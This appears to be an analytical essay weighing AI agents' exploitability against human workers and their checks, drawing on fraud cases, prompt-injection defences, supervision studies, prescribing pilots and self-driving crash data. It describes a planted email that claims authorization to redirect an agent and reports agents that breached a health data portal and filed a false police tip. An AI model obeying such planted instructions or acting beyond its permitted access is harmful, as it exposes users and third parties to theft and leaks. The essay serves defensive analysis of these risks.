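Some invented figures show how much the checks can matter. Suppose the clerk accepts 20 percent of forged requests and skips the phone call 10 percent of the time, and the second approver misses half of the forgeries that get that far. If these failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent, of the forgeries succeed. If the company then replaces the clerk with an AI agent that accepts only 10 percent of forged requests, but drops both checks to save time, 10 percent succeed and the company loses ten times as much money. The 1 percent is probably too low, since a busy Friday afternoon can make everyone careless at once, but the agent would still have to accept far fewer forgeries than the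 clerk to make up for the missing checks.

### When the checks fail for years

Institutions can also fail badly. Bernard Madoff's investment business was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC received six substantive complaints about it between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008. The 2005 version of one complaint, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

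In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the US Senate how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. He found that it had conducted two investigations and three examinations without once verifying Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In 1992 its examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who holds which securities, but they got them from Madoff, so the records couldn't independently confirm his trades.

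In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices conducted almost identical examinations of Madoff without knowing about each other, until he told one of the teams. One office drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review. The other asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades, was told the account had no activity for that period, and did not follow up. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing agency and, according to the ABA Journal, expected them to expose him the following Monday, but they never checked the account.

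The examinations may even have made the fraud worse. Madoff mentioned them to hesitant investors, and Kotz found that the SEC's failure to find anything encouraged more people to invest. Several private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and concluded that investing with Madoff was unwise.

German supervisors had similar trouble with Wirecard, a payments company that announced in June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), a report by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says the supervisors should have examined the company's accounts for 2015 to 2017 but overlooked serious allegations in the media. ESMA judged their staff skilled and their resources adequate, but the two bodies that shared the work understood each other's roles differently in cases of suspected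 fraud.

Defenders of AI systems can fairly ask for a comparison with institutions as they are, including the ones that missed Madoff. But the SEC missed him mostly because it didn't carry out a basic check. Kotz concluded that the agency could have uncovered the scheme at any time from 1992 if it had made that check and followed up on the answer.

### Instinct, social learning and procedure

Many attempted frauds fail before they reach a formal check. The essay on prompt injection at Schneier on Security divides human defences into three layers. The first is instinct, a general sense of what is normal and risky, which makes people especially careful about anything they can't undo. The second is social learning. People remember who has helped or cheated them, and emotions such as gratitude and anger lead them to respond in kind. The third is institutional procedures, such as training, approvals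 and rules about when to involve a manager.

People also stop and reconsider when something feels off, which the essay calls an "interruption reflex." A drive-through worker who gets a strange request for money can say they need to ask their boss, whereas a language model tends to make the decision itself. The essay attributes this partly to training, which rewards models for giving answers and pleasing users. It calls the missing reflex an engineering deficiency, which suggests that developers could address it.

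Some AI systems have similar checks. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asks the user before it places an order. But OpenAI decided in advance which kinds of action should make it stop, while a person may stop because of something nobody thought to list. For a drive-through, the essay proposes replacing this human reflex with a simple procedure in which the AI system handles food orders and passes everything else to a manager. This seems sensible, but it works best for jobs in which almost all legitimate requests are alike.

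The human reflex isn't very reliable either. The managers who strip-searched employees on a caller's orders had plenty of time to stop and think.

### The AI agent as a customer-service worker

In 2025 OpenAI wanted users to be able to trust its browser agent as they would a security-aware colleague. In March 2026 its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* instead compared an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, or make threats, and the worker will sometimes give in. The employer therefore uses ordinary software to cap refunds and flag suspicious emails, whatever the worker believes.

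OpenAI's reason is that attacks on agents now resemble the deception of people. In one example from 2025, a planted email looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and stated that the assistant had full authorization to process employee records. The attack worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters that scan incoming text usually miss such emails because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

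An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that can do harm. OpenAI concentrates on the action. If an agent in ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks them to confirm. Like a call-back, this check can stop a leak without recognizing the trick that caused it.

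OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. This matters because companies have good reason to use cheaper models for routine work, and smaller models can be much easier to attack, as Gray Swan's results for GPT-5.6 Luna showed. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls a human would need in the same job.

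### Which checks still work

That advice assumes that controls designed for people also suit machines. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that many of these controls target the kinds of mistakes people make. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff count instruments after surgery to make sure none is left inside the patient. People also tend to make mistakes on subjects they know little about, and they often recognize that they lack knowledge. Language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, so a manager has fewer clues about what to double-check.

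They also point out that machines allow checks that people would never put up with, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different forms. But this, like a vote among copies, helps more against occasional mistakes than against an attacker.

Some of the checks in the invoice example suit an AI agent better than others. A call-back should work almost as well for an agent as for a clerk, as long as the agent can't edit the phone numbers on file. If it can, the attacker only has to add an instruction to the email telling the agent to change the number.

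Payment limits work better in one respect, because software can enforce them without exception. But a limit that suits a person may be far too loose for a machine. A clerk who handles 40 invoices a day, with a limit of $10,000 each, can lose at most $400,000 a day, while an agent that handles 4,000 can lose $40 million. The company needs a limit on the total paid by all copies of the agent.

The second signature has to come from either another AI system, which may share the first one's weaknesses, or a person, who may not keep up. Agents can leave detailed logs, which should help auditors. But auditors still have to compare those logs with the bank's or the supplier's records, because an agent that has accepted a forged invoice will log the payment as legitimate.

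Of the checks on human experts, liability changes the most when an AI agent does the work. A clerk knows that ignoring the rules can get them fired. An AI agent has no job to lose, so the threat of a penalty has to fall on the developer, the company that uses the agent, or the user. Tang and colleagues, who compared people and agents on 16 dark patterns, warn of a "responsibility vacuum" in which none of the three reliably answers for what the agent does. They want the law to assign liability in advance, because otherwise users tend to bear the loss, and they are the least able to manage the risk.

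### What happens when people supervise an agent

The same study tested the most common safeguard, a person who watches the agent work. For half of their tasks, the 22 participants watched a recording of Operator. They could pause it, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping ahead.

Supervision raised the average share of traps that people avoided from 72 to 85 percent. Tang and colleagues write that it made people less likely to fall for the trap in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten. In four tasks everyone avoided the trap with or without supervision, and in two people did worse with it.

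The remaining failures follow a striking pattern. Nearly all of them involved the five traps where Operator, when tested by itself, had stopped to ask the user for confirmation:

| Trap | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |
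| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 | 89.9% | 98.4% |

In the five tasks where Operator had sought confirmation, people let the trap through 46 percent of the time on average, compared with 67 percent for people working alone. Only about 11 people supervised each task, so the figures for individual tasks are rough, but the results suggest that people often make the wrong decision when asked to confirm an action. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to review the details carefully before they approve an action, but this may not be enough.

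Much of the benefit came from caution, as people often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, whether or not they had identified a trap. This protects users, but a supervisor who stops the agent too readily loses much of the value of using an agent.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They noticed slightly fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, often missing some of them, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Participants watched one agent for part of an hour-long session. An employee who has to approve hundreds of actions a day would probably pay less attention.

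### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has tried more formal supervision. In January 2026 the state made an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), a physician initially approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and reviewers assess the risk of any disagreement between physician and system. If the system proves safe, physicians instead review renewals soon after it issues them.

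Accounts differ on how many prescription renewals are reviewed. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, then a random sample of about 10 percent. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, notes that the incidents Doctronic has reported ranked no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards.

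A second pilot goes further by letting an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

This resembles how a hospital trains a new doctor, and it is a reasonable test of ordinary performance, but the numbers are small. If the system made a serious mistake with one patient in a hundred, there would still be a 37 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients.

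Staged review is a poor test of exploitability because the first few hundred patients probably have no reason to try to trick the system. Someone who wants a drug they shouldn't have could wait until the reviews become less frequent. A 10 percent sample would probably miss a single fraudulent request, though it would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of 20. The physician would still have to recognize the trick.

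The restrictions on what the systems can prescribe are a better defence against exploits. Doctronic's system can only renew existing prescriptions, and Nolla's can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Like a payment limit, these restrictions reduce the harm even when an exploit fully succeeds.

### Incident reports, outside assessors and delays

Other checks apply to developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes incident-reporting laws in two states. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An agent's payment of one forged invoice would probably not count as a critical incident under either law, so these laws do little to replace a company's own audit.

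Some developers have also given outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

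The Madoff fraud makes the comparison with bank examiners less reassuring. Assessors inside a company can see much more than outsiders, but they still depend on the company for most of their evidence. Their presence may also reassure customers about risks they weren't asked to study.

Two incidents from 2026 show how long it can take people to find out about problems with AI systems. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in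 detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

In both incidents, the agents did things their developers had not intended, without an outsider exploiting them, and the direct harm seems to have been small. But an attacker trying to stay hidden would probably be harder to detect than an agent that nobody had told to hide. A 72-hour reporting deadline also helps little if the developer takes two months to notice an incident. If a company's agent had paid a forged invoice, the thief would probably have emptied the account that received the money by then.

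## Which human standard could set a tolerable level

Anyone who proposes "no worse than a human" as a standard for AI systems has to say whether they mean the average worker, the best expert, an expert backed by the usual checks, or the person the system would replace. The same system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Four people to compare with

In the forged invoice example, an average clerk accepted 20 percent of forged requests and an AI agent accepted 10 percent. A phone call to the supplier and a second signature cut the clerk's losses to 1 percent of forgeries. Suppose also that the best clerks accept 5 percent. Suppose too that the company considering the agent is a small one, whose owner pays the bills alone and accepts 30 percent.

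| Human standard | Forgeries that succeed | Does the agent pass without any checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Average clerk, no checks | 20% | Yes |
| Best clerk, no checks | 5% | No |
| Average clerk with both checks | 1% | No |
| The owner it would replace | 30% | Yes |

If both checks stayed in place and caught the agent's mistakes as often as they catch the clerk's, 0.5 percent of forgeries would succeed, and the agent would meet every standard in the table.

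The average worker is usually the easiest standard to measure, but the average includes people whom nobody would knowingly put in charge of payments. The best expert is a sensible standard for a company's largest transfers, but there are too few such experts to handle everyone's invoices. The most relevant standard for deciding whether to use a system is the alternative to it, which is usually the person it would replace, together with the checks that person works under.

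This standard has problems too. It is low wherever people do the job badly now, so a developer could justify a weak system by selling it to the worst-run companies. The system also sometimes replaces nobody. Most people who let an agent read their email never had an assistant, and instructions planted in an email do little harm to someone who reads the email themselves.

Britain had to choose a human standard for self-driving cars. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, suggested three: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. Parliament chose "careful and competent" in 2024, and the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes principles for applying that standard. It explains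 that the average driver is a lower standard because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It rejects anything higher than careful and competent, partly because nobody has defined such a standard and partly because it would delay the cars' safety benefits.

Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public attitudes for the Department for Transport, note that even the chosen standard lacks a clear definition. The safety charity RoSPA warned that comparisons with human drivers as a whole can hide differences in experience, impairment and driving conditions. The government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

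### What the crash figures compare

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, provides the most detailed comparison of this kind. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Based on Waymo's figures, they were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for average local drivers over the same distance. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury.

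The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, but the sample there was small.

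The main difficulty was deciding what to count. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers judged that only 22 percent of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars were serious enough for a reasonable person to report. Comparing how exploitable people and AI agents are raises a similar problem, because developers can log every attack on an agent but nobody counts the phishing emails that people delete.

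The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two other limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, where 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury.

Both analyses use the average driver, a standard that Streetsblog USA (2026) called "way too low" in its headline. Waymo has also compared its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it cannot give a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo, a careful driver would need less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. Even a very good driver would find that hard because the count includes crashes that someone else caused, so Waymo may well meet this standard too. Waymo most directly replaces taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but there is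 no adequate public data on their crash rates.

### How much safer people want the machine to be

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked roughly a thousand people in China and South Korea to judge various annual rates of road deaths. Some judged the rates for human drivers and others for self-driving cars. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of each group would accept and concluded that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

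But people also said they would accept less risk than they already live with. Half of the Korean participants would accept about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, when the actual figure was 8.5. If regulators applied that limit literally, they would have to ban ordinary cars. For self-driving cars, the participants would accept about 0.22 deaths.

Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 37 percent of people in Britain would use a self-driving car that was as safe as a careful and competent driver. This rose to 57 percent if the car was slightly safer and to about three quarters if it was much safer.

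Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, link such demands to a general distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone with that belief may be comparing the self-driving car with an inflated view of their own driving, which is yet another human standard. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer disproportionately from drivers' mistakes, view self-driving cars more favourably than drivers do.

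Public opinion is therefore a poor guide to exactly how much risk to allow, but it is good evidence that most of the public won't be satisfied with machines that are only as safe as people. Waymo's cars have about a fifth to a sixth as many injury crashes as the average driver, so they would roughly meet the demand for a fourfold or fivefold improvement. No AI agent that reads email has a comparable record against human assistants.

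### Rates, totals and time

An AI system can have a lower failure rate than a person and still fail more times in total if it handles much more work. Suppose a clerk receives 50 forged invoices a year and pays 1 percent of them, or one every two years. An AI system that receives 50,000 and pays 0.1 percent has a tenth of the clerk's failure rate, but it pays 50 forged invoices a year, a hundred times as many as the clerk.

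A defender of the system can reply that it does the work of a thousand clerks, who together would have paid 500. This is a good answer, because a fair comparison has to hold the amount of work constant. Waymo and IIHS compare crashes per mile for the same reason, instead of comparing Waymo's whole fleet with one driver. The comparison should also allow for any extra work that automation brings. If the company uses the system to deal with ten times as many suppliers and receives ten times as many forgeries, the losses go back up to 500, though the extra business may be worth more than the added losses.

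Holding the work constant isn't enough, because the figure of 50 doesn't measure how the mistakes are spread over time. The clerks' 500 mistakes are probably spread through the year, but an attacker who finds a forgery that always fools the system can keep using it. Over 250 working days, 50,000 forgeries come to 200 a day. If all of them began to work, the system would pay 500 in two and a half days, as many as the clerks pay in a year. If nobody noticed for a month of 21 working days, it would pay 4,200.

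The company therefore needs to know three things about both the system and the workforce it would replace: the expected loss for the same work, the chance that many decisions fail together, and how long such a failure would last before someone stopped it. Vendors and researchers mostly publish results closer to expected loss. The other two depend heavily on how the company sets up the system.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

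Safety regulators have dealt with rare disasters for decades, and some set numerical limits on risk without comparing machines with people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed that a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. It proposed that a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable.

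Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the people responsible have made it "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the three regions of risk to a 1992 document about nuclear power stations.

HSE also proposed a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident that would kill 50 or more people at once is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose each of 50 workers at a plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying on the job each year. Each worker's risk is within the limit for workers, and there would be an average of one death every 40 years. If the whole risk comes from a single explosion that would kill all 50, the average is the same, but the explosion's 1 in 2,000 chance is above the limit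 for disasters. Primatech, a consultancy, similarly points out that putting a second operator in a dangerous place increases the risk to the group but leaves each person's risk unchanged.

HSE's numbers don't transfer to stolen money or leaked data. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how people use the numbers even within industry. But HSE's structure would suit AI exploitability quite well. A regulator could set one limit on the average loss from attacks and another on the chance that one exploit works across a whole fleet. Within those limits, developers would still have to add any precaution that was cheap for the protection it gave. Even an agent that was harder to fool than the clerk would need a spending cap, because a cap costs very little. A standard based only on human performance lacks this requirement,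 which seems to be its greatest weakness.

### An attacker looks for the worst case

Crash rates can predict future crashes reasonably well because other drivers are not looking for a car's blind spots to exploit. Suppose a car misjudges one road layout in every ten million it encounters. Under ordinary conditions, this weakness hardly affects the crash rate. But if someone discovered the layout and reproduced it with a few cones, they could cause the mistake almost every time, and the car's earlier record would not have revealed the danger. KataGo also had an excellent record before anyone searched it for weaknesses.

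Past rates of successful attacks are only slightly better predictors. A system may have faced few attacks because it had nothing worth stealing, which changes when its owner connects it to a bank account. One published exploit can also make last year's figures useless. The human record has a similar problem, because much of it comes from a time when elaborate frauds took a lot of labour.

A fair test with a stated attack budget is a better guide, especially if the results include the best attack found as well as the average. But it is still less informative than ordinary reliability testing. An engineer can use data from thousands of similar valves to estimate how often one will fail, whereas a failed search for exploits doesn't show what a better attacker would find.

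The British government left cyber resilience out of its proposed safety principles for self-driving cars because it thinks other parts of the regulations can handle it better. That is sensible, but it means that one of the most carefully developed human standards for an AI system was designed mainly for ordinary driving. Evidence that a car drives as well as a careful and competent person is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when someone tries to make it crash.

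### Is it a double standard to ask for more?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about transparency. Many people want AI systems to explain their decisions, but Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that this holds machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because people overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. They review evidence that human decision-making is often opaque too, and argue that AI does little worse in some respects and better in others.

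Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in steps before rejecting it. The same steps would look like this for exploitability:

1. AI systems are no more exploitable than human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be less exploitable.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to worry about this.

The first premise is true of some systems and attacks and false of others. Part of the original reasoning carries over, because people also overestimate how well experts resist traps. For example, strong chess players badly overestimated how many masters would find the short mate. Critics apply a double standard when they compare AI agents with an imaginary clerk who never pays a forged invoice.

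The second premise is much harder to defend. If people and machines are equally easy to fool, that may be a reason to improve both. The machine may also be far easier to improve, and then fairness to the software would be a strange reason to leave the weakness in place. Exploitability also differs from opacity because other people can use it deliberately and repeatedly. An opaque decision is not necessarily worse because a thousand others are opaque too, but a weakness shared by a thousand agents is worth far more to a thief than a weakness in one.

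In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency for two kinds of situation. A double standard for exploitability is worth considering for at least three reasons.

Developers choose what to release, whereas nobody designed people to trust a familiar voice. A company that knows about an exploit can delay a product, restrict what it does or pay for more testing, which is a good reason to expect more effort from developers. But that ability doesn't justify demanding a system with no exploits, since nobody knows how to build one.

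Another reason is consent. HSE's limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, who have more say over the risk and get paid for taking it. Someone who installs an AI agent has accepted some risk, but the friends whose messages it reads have not. Defenders can fairly reply that bank customers don't choose the clerks who handle their money either. The consent argument is stronger when the agent creates a new risk than when it takes over one that people already faced.

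Responsibility is also more concentrated, because a few companies make decisions that affect millions of agents. One repair can protect all of them, so holding those companies to a higher standard is a fairly efficient way to prevent harm. The same concentration makes a developer's mistakes more serious, since customers can do little to correct them.

### What it costs to refuse

A stricter standard also harms people if it keeps humans in a job that a machine would do better. Waymo estimates that its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have been. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people wrongly believe they drive better than average, and that this is slowing the adoption of vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. To save that many, self-driving cars would have to replace a large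 share of human driving and stay about as safe in places unlike Waymo's current cities, which get little snow. But losing even a small part of that benefit would be a serious harm.

Some researchers have therefore argued for allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are slightly safer than the average driver. Liu and colleagues reply that this may backfire, because the cars would still cause many accidents and the public might overreact and reject them. This worry seems reasonable, though it is about how people respond to the risk, not how large the risk is.

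The company with a thousand clerks faces the same choice on a smaller scale. In an ordinary year the clerks pay 500 forged invoices and the AI system pays 50, so refusing the system means paying 450 more each year. But someone might find an exploit that works on the system every time. If such an exploit would go unnoticed for a month and lead the system to pay 4,200 forged invoices, the system is still better on average unless the chance of this is above about 11 percent a year. The company might reasonably refuse the system at a lower chance if paying 4,200 forged invoices at once would bankrupt it.

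Nobody can estimate that chance from last year's losses, but the company can limit the damage. Suppose it caps the system's daily payments so that an attacker can't get more than the usual 200 forgeries through in a day, and checks its accounts well enough to stop any exploit within two days. An attack that worked every time would then get 400 forged invoices paid. Even if that happened once every year, the system would pay about 450 forged invoices a year, fewer than the clerks do.
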